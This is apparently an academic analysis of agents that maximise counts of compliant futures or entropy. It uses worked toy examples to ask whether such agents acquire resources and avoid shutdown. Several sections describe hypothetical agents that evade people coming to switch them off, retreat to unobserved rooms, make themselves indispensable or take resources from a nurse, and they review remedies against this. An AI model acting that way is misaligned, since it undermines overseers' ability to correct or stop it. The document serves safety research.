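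One environment has four rooms of five by five squares, connected by narrow openings, with food in a far corner of each room. The agent can stay put or move in up to eight directions. It loses one unit of energy at every step and can store up to 100. Once its energy reaches zero, it can only do nothing. The agent avoids that state because it has no future entropy.

The occupancy agent stores energy and uses it to roam through all four rooms. Unless meals are small, it visits every square. When its energy runs low, it stops wandering and heads for food with little or no variation. A second agent gets a reward for staying alive and acts at random 45 per cent of the time, a rate chosen so that both agents survive equally long. It spends most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which only moves at random, starves before seeing much of the arena.

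The roaming might seem to conflict with a retreat from constraints. In another experiment, an agent moves a cart with a pole balanced on it, and the episode ends if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. An agent rewarded for surviving keeps the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent swings it from side to side and sometimes takes the cart close to the ends of the track. By contrast, the entropy-rewarded agents in the pendulum task stayed closer to upright as the temperature rose.

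Much of the difference probably comes from how the agents choose actions. In the pendulum tests, the agents took their most likely action at each step. The occupancy agent draws its actions at random, and many of its possible futures pass near the edge. An agent that always moves to the state with the highest count is more like the pendulum agents, so it would probably retreat more and roam less.

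### When chance looks like freedom

An occupancy agent that also values the entropy of resulting states can mistake noise for options. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that any action there moves the agent to a random neighbouring square. The agent spends more time in the noisy room when it gives more weight to the entropy of states. A higher discount factor reduces this, because a far-sighted agent takes into account that it can't reliably reach food from there.

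*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows the mistake in a smaller example. An agent of this kind makes only one choice, between READ, which has a certain result in any given environment, and NOISE, which has two equally likely results. If the agent weights both kinds of entropy equally, it picks READ with probability 1/3 and NOISE with probability 2/3, which makes all three possible outcomes equally likely. Counting state paths leads to the same mistake.

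Agents that value only the entropy of their own actions are not drawn to noise in this way. In a version of the cart task where actions often failed on one half of the track, these agents spent less time on that half as failures became more common.

Valuing the entropy of states can also lead an agent to give another creature more room to move. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent control of a fence around a randomly moving pet. An agent that valued only its own action entropy left the fence open about half the time, but one that gave equal weight to the entropy of states left it open nearly all the time. However, the agent does this because the pet's movements add variety, and it would do the same for any other moving object that the fence held back.

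### Beyond toy environments

All of these results come from simulations in which the experimenters listed the available actions and failure conditions in advance. For the grids, they also calculated the best policies numerically. The grid results therefore show how an agent behaves if it pursues the objective perfectly, which is useful for a comparison with POWER, but they don't show that training would give an agent this objective. The pendulum and hopping robot results show that standard training methods can produce similar behaviour when designers deliberately reward entropy.

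Some of the agents' behaviour is also built into the environments. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that occupancy agents appear to have goals only because the way the model divides the world into actions and states contains an implicit constraint in favour of survival. For example, the modellers gave the starved agent only one action. None of these experiments includes anyone who gives the agent orders or might want to change its rules.

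*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) relaxes another simplification: the agent doesn't know whether a food source has food until it gets there. The five-by-five grid has food sources in two opposite corners, and the agent can store 30 units of energy. It roams when it has more than about 15 units and heads for food when it has less. It travels between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an agent with a similar lifespan that uses active inference, a rival method in which agents seek preferred states and try to reduce their uncertainty. The agent therefore still roams under some uncertainty about the world, though Mylonas and Moreno-Bote call the environment a toy example.

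For language models, a raw count of possible outputs would mostly measure paraphrases, because a model can phrase the same action in countless ways. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, avoid this by converting text into numerical representations that are similar for descriptions of the same situation. They then estimate how much information the model's current action gives about its state some steps later, which is a form of empowerment.

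Researchers tested a method for estimating empowerment on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates closely followed directly calculated values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In the grid, a model confined to two squares by boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest. More empowered agents also tended to do better at their tasks.

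Song and colleagues measure the options that a model's behaviour gives it, but they do not train models to seek options or test whether models prefer having them. Their measure also does not distinguish permitted from forbidden actions, so a model might raise its score by breaking a rule. To detect a preference for compliant futures, an evaluator would have to exclude forbidden actions and check whether the model still chose states with more options when its task gave it no reason to.

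## Does preferring compliant futures lead an agent to acquire resources?

An agent that counts compliant futures will acquire resources as long as they open more permitted futures than they close. It has no use for resource units it can't spend before its horizon, and it will turn units down if holding them brings enough duties. How much risk it takes for a big gain depends on whether it averages the count or the logarithm of the count. The worked examples below are new.

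### How many futures a unit buys

Suppose a robot has ten steps left. At each step it may spend one unit of some supply or spend nothing, and no rule limits its spending. With no units it has one possible future. With one unit it has 11, because it can spend the unit at any of the ten steps or keep it. With three units it can spend none (1 way), one (10 ways), two (45 ways) or all three (120 ways), for a total of 176 futures. Each state records how many units are left, so each future is a different state path.

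| Units at the start | Futures over ten steps | Futures added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 56 | 45 |
| 3 | 176 | 120 |
| 5 | 638 | 252 |
| 6 | 848 | 210 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 0 |

Each unit up to the fifth adds more futures than the one before. After that the gains shrink, and the eleventh unit adds nothing because the robot has only ten steps to spend them in. With a horizon of a hundred steps, the robot would prefer to have a hundred units.

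POWER has no fixed horizon, so every extra unit of stock raises it here. If each level of stock is a separate state with an independent uniform reward, a patient robot with k units can settle at any of k + 1 levels, which gives it a POWER of (k + 1)/(k + 2). That is 11/12 with ten units and 12/13 with eleven.

Acquiring units also takes time. Suppose the robot starts with nothing and can place a single order. Each unit it orders delays the start of work by one step. If it orders three, it has seven steps left in which to spend up to three units, giving it 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 futures. Ordering two gives it 37 and ordering four gives it 57, so it orders three. Gallow makes a similar point about himself in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time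 it would take to get it.

### Why more never hurts in the standard argument

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, argue that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent's possible actions in a region depend on the resources it assigns there, and some actions produce new resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. It can always halt and can leave resources unassigned, so extra resources never remove an action.

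Their central theorem is about a region to which the agent is indifferent, because its score there is the same whatever happens. It has two conditions:

- The agent can extract resources from the region with a plan that pays back whatever it uses, as solar panels repay the energy that went into making them.
- Those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources.

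Every optimal plan then extracts something from the region. A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

Part of this carries over to the counting agent. If extra units bring no new rules, any future that complies when the agent has fewer units also complies when it has more, so the count can't fall. The counting agent also gains from any additional permitted path, even a pointless one, whereas a maximiser gains from resources only if they allow something better than its best existing plan.

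But a counting agent is rarely indifferent to a region, because it can act there. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently destroys the bit, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent wants 1s in every region except one, whose bits it doesn't care about. It will burn all the bits in that region, or all but one, provided the other regions start with enough 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares invite the reader to think of that region as the one where humans live.

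Now put a counting agent in a universe with two intact bits and no stored energy, where it can wait, burn a bit or flip one at each step. With one step left, two intact bits give it three possible next states (wait, or burn either bit). One intact bit and one unit of energy also give it three (wait, burn or flip). With two steps left:

- two intact bits, no energy: 3 (wait) + 2 × 3 (burn either) = 9
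- one intact bit, one unit of energy: 3 (wait) + 1 (burn) + 2 (flip) = 6

With three steps left, the agent therefore waits instead of burning a bit. If it had a hundred intact bits, it would burn one, because that leaves 29,602 futures, compared with 20,001 if it waits. But it has no reason to burn the last bit, since an agent with plenty of energy and nothing to use it on has only one future.

So the counting agent uses up some of the region and keeps the rest. This offers little reassurance to anyone who lives there, because the agent keeps the remaining bits so that it can continue rearranging them.

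Rules against force make more difference. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that a powerful agent will trade with people only while it gains more by trading than by taking things by force. If an agent's rules forbid force and the forbidden actions are removed from its options, it can get what people own only through trade, gifts or other permitted means, however powerful it is.

### Holdings that bring duties

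Ownership often comes with obligations. Someone who keeps controlled drugs may have to guard them, record every dose and be present for inspections. In such cases, the assumption that more resources never remove an action fails.

Consider a hospital robot that can hold up to four sets of equipment. It can work in two rooms without any equipment, and each set qualifies it to work in one more room. Each set beyond the second also requires it to stay on call for emergencies, which puts two rooms off limits. At each step, it can stay where it is or move to any other permitted room, so with n permitted rooms it has n⁵ futures over five steps.

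| Sets held | Rooms it could enter | Permitted rooms | Five-step count | Restricted POWER | POWER ignoring the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 243 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 243 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 32 | 0.667 | 0.857 |

The last two columns assume independent uniform rewards. A robot that counts compliant futures stops at two sets. So does a robot that seeks restricted POWER, because it loses the same rooms. A robot that seeks POWER and ignores the rules takes all four sets, so the other two stop because of the constraints rather than the counting.

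The result also depends on how easily the robot can get rid of its duties. If it can hand back all but two sets in a single step, its count rises to 1,024 with three sets and 528 with four. Taking a third set then doesn't lower its count, but taking a fourth still does.

Duties can also give an agent a reason to acquire things. Suppose the robot with ten steps must spend a unit at the last one. With no units, it can't comply. With one unit it has one compliant future, with three it has 46, and with ten it has 512. Any agent that obeys its rules will therefore want the first unit, whether or not it counts futures, but only counting them gives it a reason to want the other nine.

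Gallow points out two other drawbacks of having more options. Choosing takes longer, and people may resent and compete with someone who has more options than they do. A count of compliant futures leaves out the extra time, and it includes the resentment and competition only if the model covers how people react.

### Nine sure options or a long shot

Acquiring resources on a large scale is usually a gamble, so it matters how an agent weighs a small chance of a huge gain. For example, an agent might have to choose between nine final options for certain and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of a thousand options and a 99 per cent chance of only one. Neither choice breaks a rule, and each option is a different final state with an independent uniform reward.

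| What the agent maximises | Nine sure options | The gamble | Chance of winning needed to prefer the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 9 | 10.99 | 0.8% |
| Expected logarithm of the count | 2.20 | 0.07 | 32% |
| POWER | 0.900 | 0.505 | 80% |

An agent that maximises the expected count takes the gamble, and the other two refuse it. POWER cannot exceed 1 here, so an agent that seeks it will refuse any prize, however large, if the chance of winning is below 80 per cent. The expected count has no upper limit, so a one-in-a-million chance of ten billion options contributes 10,000 to it, far more than nine.

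An agent that maximises the logarithm of its number of options, as the entropy-maximising agents in experiments effectively do, is much more cautious. It would give up nine sure final states for a 1 per cent chance of winning only if the prize were more than 9¹⁰⁰ options, a 96-digit number. But counts of paths can reach that size over a long horizon. Two connected rooms offer 2ʰ paths over h steps, so the agent would accept a 1 per cent chance of getting into them once the horizon is longer than about 320 steps. An agent that seeks POWER would still refuse, because the two rooms have a POWER of only 2/3.

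Reward maximisers will also take some risks to get resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. Money, energy or computing power might widen that range in every direction by making the agent more effective at whatever it tries to do. If so, every expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to get the resource. Tarsney concedes that this is an idealisation, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. How small the risk must be depends on the maximiser's goals, but for a counting agent it depends only on the numbers of futures.

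### Putting a cap on the count

A designer could make huge prizes less attractive by capping the count. Under this rule, which Foster calls "censored cardinality", each option adds to a menu's score until the menu has k options, and further options add nothing. The capped count satisfies only half of Pattanaik and Xu's third condition. Adding the same new item to two menus never reverses their ranking, but removing a shared item can break a tie. With a cap of three, menus of three and four items tie, but removing the same item from both leaves menus of two and three items, and the larger one ranks higher.

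With a cap of 800 futures, the robot with ten steps has no reason to want more than six units, because six already give it 848 futures. The cap also makes the long shot worth 0.01 × 800 + 0.99 = 8.99, just less than the nine sure options.

A cap makes the agent indifferent to further resources, not averse to them, so it might still take more by chance or for some other goal. Uncertainty also weakens the cap. Suppose the cap is 176 futures, enough for three working units, but each unit has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. The expected capped count is about 142 with three units, 170 with four and 175 with five. Each extra unit brings the count closer to 176, but it never gets there, so the robot always gains a little by adding to its reserve. It would stop only if adding units had some drawback.

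Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a related concern about agents that accept any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. Such an agent could pass the threshold by building a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without limit. An agent with a capped count of compliant futures could do the same unless the rules forbid it.

### Acquiring resources at other people's expense

Suppose the robot and a nurse share a pool of twelve units, and each has ten steps in which to spend them. With six units each, both have 848 futures. If the robot takes ten units, it has 1,024 futures and the nurse has 56. The robot gains 176 futures and the nurse loses 792, yet the robot has broken no rule. Capping the robot's count at 800 would remove its reason to take more than six units. Having it maximise the sum of both counts would also remove that reason, because the sum is 1,696 for the equal split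 and 1,080 if the robot takes ten.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found a similar side effect in simulations of AI assistants that help a single user. An assistant that chooses actions to increase the user's empowerment can unintentionally reduce a bystander's. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the grid worlds they generated, and it depended on the layout and strongly on the assistant's objective and capability. The assistants were increasing the user's options rather than their own, but a counting agent could overlook third parties in the same way.

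Leaving a nurse short of supplies is a long way from disempowering humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue resources.
- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The first does not establish the second, and the second does not establish the third. He argues that even if agents tend to preserve their options, someone still has to show that they would do so even if it caused a catastrophe. He also notes that an agent might seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales. These points are part of his case against Turner and colleagues' conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

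His point about degree applies to counting agents too. In the examples above, the horizon, the duties, the cap and what the robot must give up to acquire resources all limit how much it wants. But a counting agent can't have the benign goals he mentions, because its goal is to have options. Its rules are its only moral constraints, so if they permit it to leave the nurse with two units, the nurse's loss doesn't count against doing so.

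Gallow reaches a conclusion similar to Thorstad's with a different argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about and asks which choices it is likely to make. He finds a bias towards acts that leave it more choices later, but says this is not a bias towards acquiring resources or power. One reason is that the agent may have desires about the acquisition itself. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to interrupt its calculations to gather materials. According to Gallow, the models used by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Turner and colleagues leave out such desires.

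This disagreement matters less for a counting agent, because we know its objective. That objective doesn't penalize acquiring resources in themselves, so the agent acquires them whenever that leaves it with more compliant futures.

Thorstad also reports two arguments of Gallow's that keeping options open might not lead an agent to disempower people. The first is that disempowering people might close options off, by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A count of compliant futures can include this effect. Suppose the nurse offers the robot an optional joint task at each step, but only if she has at least six units. With an equal split, the robot then has 848 × 2¹⁰, or about 870,000, futures, compared with 1,024 if it takes ten units and works alone, so it will share. But this protects only people who are useful to the robot, and only until it can get as much variety from something else.

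Gallow's second argument is that a bias towards keeping options open is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible. This is less reassuring for an agent that maximises an expected count, because it gains from security. If it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a thousand options, raising that chance to 99 per cent adds 90 to the expected count.

One agent can gain without another losing. Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's. For a counting agent, scarcity also matters. If the shared pool holds twenty units instead of twelve, the robot and the nurse can take ten each, and neither gains anything by taking more.

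Tarsney thinks predictions of power-seeking are most reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Which lesser kinds of power are useful depends on an agent's goals. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants to make the few good ones more likely. But no kind of power serves an expected-utility maximiser better than the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. He expects the theory to predict much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

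Like these maximisers, the counting agent favours total control in the extreme case. If it could move to any of S permitted states at every step, it would have Sʰ futures over h steps, the maximum for any state. In ordinary cases, its choices are easier to predict than theirs, because anyone who knows its rules and surroundings can work out the counts, whereas a maximiser's choices may depend on final goals that an observer doesn't know. The counting agent would therefore seek modest resources as predictably as total control, as long as each step is permitted and increases the count. For example, a rule against theft would not stop it from buying everything a town depends on.

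## Does it lead an agent to avoid shutdown?

An agent that counts compliant state paths avoids shutdown whenever its rules allow, whereas one that maximises its compliant share prefers to be off. If the rules include a duty to accept shutdown, the path-counting agent obeys a shutdown order, but it still has a reason to go where nobody will give that order. The calculations below are new unless the text cites a source.

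### An active agent and one that is off

Suppose an agent is in one of three permitted rooms. At each step it can stay there or move to either of the other two. A fourth action, always available, takes it into a forbidden room, where it could remain. Only a person can switch the agent off. Once off, it stays off, and the four actions are still formally defined but do nothing.

| Measure | Active | Off | Higher |
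|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, with the forbidden room available | 0.80 | 0.50 | active |
| Restricted POWER | 0.75 | 0.50 | active |
| Compliant state paths, five steps | 243 | 1 | active |
| Compliant action sequences, five steps | 243 | 1,024 | off |
| Compliant share, five steps | 0.237 | 1 | off |
| Feasible over five steps | yes | yes | tie |

The POWER figures assume that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so the highest reward among n states averages n/(n + 1). From the next step onwards, the active agent can choose among four rooms, or three if the forbidden one is excluded, while the agent that is off has only one state.

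The active agent has three permitted actions at each of five steps, and each leads to a different room, so it has 3⁵ = 243 state paths and the same number of compliant action sequences. The agent that is off has one state path, but all 4⁵ = 1,024 of its action sequences are compliant. The compliant share of the 1,024 possible sequences is therefore 0.237 for the active agent and 1 for the agent that is off. Both agents have at least one compliant future, so feasibility does not distinguish them.

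If no rule forbids it, an agent that counts state paths moves away from someone who comes to switch it off. It would do this even if evading the person took four of its five steps, because one free step at the end still gives it three futures, while being switched off leaves it one.

This prediction is firmer than Turner and colleagues' prediction about reward maximisers, since their corollary on shutdown covers only most goals. If a patient maximiser could settle in any of the three rooms or in the off state, and its goal gave each a different reward, it would choose the off state for one in four of the shuffled versions of that goal, while the path-counting agent would never choose it.

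### Idle actions and what to divide by

The switched-off agent's 1,024 action sequences all describe the same future, in which nothing happens. As with the hospital robot, their number depends on how many idle actions the modeller lists. One idle action gives 1 sequence, two give 32, three give 243 (the same as the active agent) and four give 1,024.

Turner and colleagues keep every action available in every state, including terminal ones, whereas Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a dead agent a single action. An agent that counted action sequences would favour shutdown under the first convention and avoid it under the second, even though the machine is the same. Actions that have no effect change neither POWER nor the state-path count. Both would change if a switched-off agent moved around Dreamland's network of harmless states.

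The share avoids this problem, but it is higher for an agent that is off than for an active agent that could take a forbidden action. Over twenty steps, the active agent's share falls to 0.003.

The share also depends on how the modeller lists the active agent's moves. Suppose each permitted move appears twice, once for each of two identical motors, while the forbidden move appears once. Six of the seven actions are then permitted, and the five-step share rises from 0.237 to 0.463, although the agent can't reach any new states. If the modeller deletes the forbidden action before calculating the share, every remaining sequence is compliant and both agents have a share of 1. The share can therefore differ between states only while the agent is still able to break its rules.

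### Absolute and relative entropy

A similar choice arises for agents that seek varied action. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues contrast two ways of rewarding variety. Absolute entropy is simply the entropy of the agent's own choice. Relative entropy compares that choice with a default policy, a standard pattern of behaviour:

relative entropy = the sum, over actions a, of π(a) × ln(π₀(a)/π(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and π₀(a) is the probability that the default policy takes it. The sum is never above zero, and it equals zero when the agent copies the default.

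With absolute entropy, the agent avoids death, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as an implicit survival instinct. With relative entropy and a default policy that is uniform over the actions available in each state, the agent can score zero in any state, dead or alive. It therefore has no preference between the two, and it dies very quickly in their four-room world with food.

Adding constraints breaks that tie. Suppose the default policy picks uniformly among all four actions in every state, so that it gives each five-step sequence a probability of 1/4⁵. The agent may use only the M compliant sequences. If it gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its relative entropy over the five steps is:

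−(the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ × 4⁵)) = (entropy of its future) − 5 ln 4

As before, the entropy of its future can reach ln M but no more, so its best score is:

ln M − 5 ln 4 = ln(M/4⁵)

This is the logarithm of the compliant share. For the active agent it is ln 0.237, or about −1.44. For the agent that is off it is ln 1 = 0, so an agent that obeys its rules and maximises relative entropy would rather be off. Other defaults give other results:

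| Default policy | Active | Off | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over four actions; all four remain after shutdown | −1.44 | 0 | off |
| Uniform over permitted actions only | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Uniform over four actions; only one remains after shutdown | −1.44 | −6.93 | active |

In the last row, the default still spreads its probability over four actions when the agent has only one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that such a default lowers every score by the same amount, which restores the ranking by absolute entropy. They find it hard to justify a default that uses actions the agent does not have.

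Massiani and colleagues remark that if an agent can collect no more entropy after it fails, this acts as an extra penalty for failing. A model that ends the entropy reward at shutdown penalises shutdown in the same way, whether or not the designers intended it.

### Agents that would rather be off

An agent that guards against slips has a reason to maximise its share of compliant futures, and therefore to seek shutdown. Some researchers have proposed deliberately giving AI systems this goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers a system whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. Its designers put it in a weak enclosure with a shutdown button just outside. A system that can't get out does the useful work instead, while one capable enough to worry its designers gets out and presses the button.

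Conitzer lists several ways this could go wrong. Before shutting down, the system might start other powerful AI systems to make sure its shutdown lasts, or delay while it arranges better conditions for its plan. If it can't yet shut itself down, it may gather power to do so. A share-maximising agent would have similar incentives but would use only permitted means. For instance, it might behave in alarming but lawful ways so that someone presses the switch.

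Such an agent may also do very little work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that shuts down at the first opportunity as fairly safe but not very useful.

### Prohibitions and positive duties

All the figures so far assume that the rules only forbid things. If the rules also impose a positive duty to be in a particular room at the fifth step, the active agent can choose freely for four steps and must then enter that room. It therefore has 3⁴ = 81 compliant paths, a share of 81/1,024, or 0.079. The agent that is off can't go to the room, so its count, share and feasibility all fall to zero.

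The duty therefore makes every kind of agent in this comparison avoid shutdown. The slip-guarding agent, which preferred to be off, now has to stay on. An agent that only obeys its rules, without counting compliant futures, also has to stay on, because shutdown would make it break a rule.

Designers can prevent this by making the duty conditional, so that the agent must be in the room at the fifth step only if it is still on. An agent that is off then complies again, with one path and a share of 1. The path-counting agent still prefers its 81 futures to one. The slip-guarding agent now has more reason to be off, because being off frees it from a duty it might fail.

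### A duty to accept shutdown

Suppose the rules also forbid the agent from blocking or ignoring a shutdown order from an authorised person. After an order, resisting has no compliant continuations and accepting has one, so the agent accepts, however many futures it would have had without the order. A reward maximiser restricted to permitted actions would also accept, so the obedience comes from the constraint, not from counting futures.

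The rules can still conflict. If the duty to be in the room is unconditional, an order to shut down leaves the agent with no compliant future whatever it does. Every option then has a count of zero, so the count gives the agent no reason to accept the order rather than resist it. The designers have to specify which duty takes priority.

The duty also has to be a constraint, not just a large penalty. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that an ordinary utility scale can't express an absolute rule against evading shutdown, because the difference in utility between complying and evading would have to be infinite. They propose lexical priority, under which the agent rules out options that violate the shutdown instruction and then uses its other tasks to choose among the rest.

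A finite penalty for resisting shutdown fails when the agent has enough steps left. If the penalty equals a million futures, the agent accepts shutdown with twelve steps left, because staying on would give it only 531,441 futures. With thirteen steps left it resists, because staying on would give it 1,594,323. The counting agent already gives its constraints lexical priority.

Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, proved that under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its own shutdown button will try to prevent it from being pressed if the agent prefers what will happen otherwise. One assumption is that the agent cares about interfering with the button only for its effects. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may want one thing in general and another once someone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat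 something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

A counting agent with a duty to accept shutdown would rather stay on, but it stops when someone tells it to. It also cares whether it has interfered with the shutdown button after an order, so Thornley's assumption that the agent is indifferent to such interference no longer holds. But the agent may also learn to act where nobody is watching, so that nobody tells it to stop.

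### Going where nobody will ask

A hypothetical hospital has a main wing and an annexe, each with three permitted rooms. At each step in the main wing, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches the agent off before it moves. Nobody ever comes to the annexe. The rules require the agent to accept shutdown but don't specify which wing it should be in.

With h steps left in the main wing, the expected count is:

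Eₕ = 0.9 × 3 × Eₕ₋₁ + 0.1 × 1

The first term covers the case where nobody switches the agent off and it picks one of three rooms. The second covers shutdown, which leaves one path. Starting from E₀ = 1, the values for the next five steps are 2.8, 7.7, 20.8, 56.2 and 151.9. The agent has 243 futures over five steps in the annexe, compared with 151.9 in the main wing, so it goes to the annexe. If the journey takes one step and offers no choices, the agent stays in the main wing at short horizons and leaves when it looks eleven or more steps ahead.

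The expectation matters here because a raw count of state paths would treat being switched off as a fourth option at each step. That would give 364 paths in the main wing, and the agent would stay. But this count mistakes chance events for choices, and it would be unwise to rely on that mistake for safety.

Reward maximisers confined to permitted actions have a similar incentive. At a discount rate of 0.9, restricted POWER is about 0.62 in the main wing and 0.75 in the annexe. For a known goal, the agent prefers the annexe if it values its best room more than being off, as it does in three-quarters of the versions of a goal with four different rewards. The slip-guarding agent has the opposite incentive. If the switch works at once and leaves no chance of an error, the agent's expected share is 0.405 in the main wing and 0.237 in the annexe, so it stays close to the people who might switch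 it off.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues for a general version of this incentive. If an agent treats its goal as settled, any chance that people will override the agent lowers how much of its goal it can expect to achieve, so it benefits from reducing that chance, whatever the goal is. Clark adds that a benevolent goal does not remove the incentive. An agent that cares about everyone's welfare has a reason not to destroy people, but it could still manage the few who can stop it, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total.

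The path-counting agent fits Clark's conditions closely. Its aim is fixed and doesn't depend on anyone's welfare, and the agent doesn't regard shutdown as evidence that it has made a mistake. Clark excludes agents that are truly uncertain about their objectives, and concedes that an incentive of unknown size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. In the two wings the size is known, because the annexe offers 91 more expected futures.

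An agent can also lower the chance of shutdown while staying where it is. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an agent that obeys every shutdown request can make itself indispensable, so that switching it off would do serious harm and a sensible person would never ask. For example, a hospital robot might get everyone's permission to take over the ventilators and then become the only one able to run them.

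### Rules against steering

One remedy is to credit the agent, whenever someone switches it off, with all the futures it would have had if left on. Both wings then score 243, and the agent no longer gains by going to the annexe. Carey and Everitt review this approach, known as utility indifference, and report that it gives an agent no reason to maintain equipment used only during shutdown, to make sure it receives correct instructions, or to avoid building other agents that resist shutdown.

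The duty to accept shutdown fills the first of those gaps. If the agent let its switch break and someone then pressed it, the agent would stay on and breach the duty. Those futures would not count, so the main wing's score would fall from 243 to about 143. The duty doesn't fill the other two gaps unless the designers extend it.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more general method for parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means to its ends, such as people's political beliefs. The agent evaluates each action as if those parts had developed as they would under some default action. If the default is to stay in the main wing, the agent evaluates the annexe as if it still faced a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at each step there. Both wings then score 151.9, so the agent again gains nothing by moving.

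If the annexe has a fourth permitted room, its score under the same method is about 628, so the agent moves there for the extra room, where nobody can switch it off. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may still affect the protected part of the world as a side effect. They regard the method as safe only when such side effects are unlikely to do harm. The chance of shutdown doesn't meet that condition here, because a single move made for a reason unrelated to shutdown reduces it to zero.

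A rule that forbade only moves made in order to avoid shutdown would have the same weakness. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an agent as having an incentive to control something when controlling it is a way to gain utility, and notes that this definition leaves out side effects of the best policy.

Designers could instead forbid any action that makes a shutdown request less likely than the default would, whatever the reason. This rule keeps the robot out of the annexe even when the annexe has four rooms, but it also stops the robot from delivering medicine there. Taken literally, it forbids doing good work, since people have less reason to switch off a robot that works well. An exception for good work would also allow the robot to take over the ventilators.

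Carey and Everitt's own conditions deal with these cases better. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience.** It shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance.** It ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse, in expectation, than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting it down never leaves the person worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline.

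They prove that any such agent has a non-negative expected value for the person. Under caution, the robot can't take over the ventilators if switching it off afterwards would do harm that outweighs the good it had done. Under vigilance, it can make a delivery to the annexe if nothing there would give anyone a reason to stop it, but it can't hide there while something goes wrong. The weaker definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* lacks this protection, because an agent can meet it while resisting for a while or influencing the decision improperly, as long as it shuts down later.

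The conditions don't exclude every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power, and the conditions allow this because the overall result is still good. Vigilance and caution pose a harder problem for a counting agent because both refer to what is good for people. Its designers would have to supply estimates of that, which a list of rules does not contain.

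Thornley proposes a different solution, which is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tested this in small grid worlds. Applied to counting, it removes the annexe's advantage, because an agent that stays on for all five steps has 243 possible paths in either wing. The annexe scored higher only because it guaranteed five active steps. Clark's argument assumes that an agent can rank all outcomes, so it doesn't cover agents trained this way.

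Cullen and colleagues found that their agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game while choosing almost evenly between lengths. Thorstad objects that an agent trained this way can forgo large rewards. In one of his examples, pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five and lets the agent reach an extra coin. The trained agent picks between the short and long games at random, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand more coins. A hospital robot trained this way might have no reason to move out of the path of a runaway trolley.

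### How hard is shutdown to secure?

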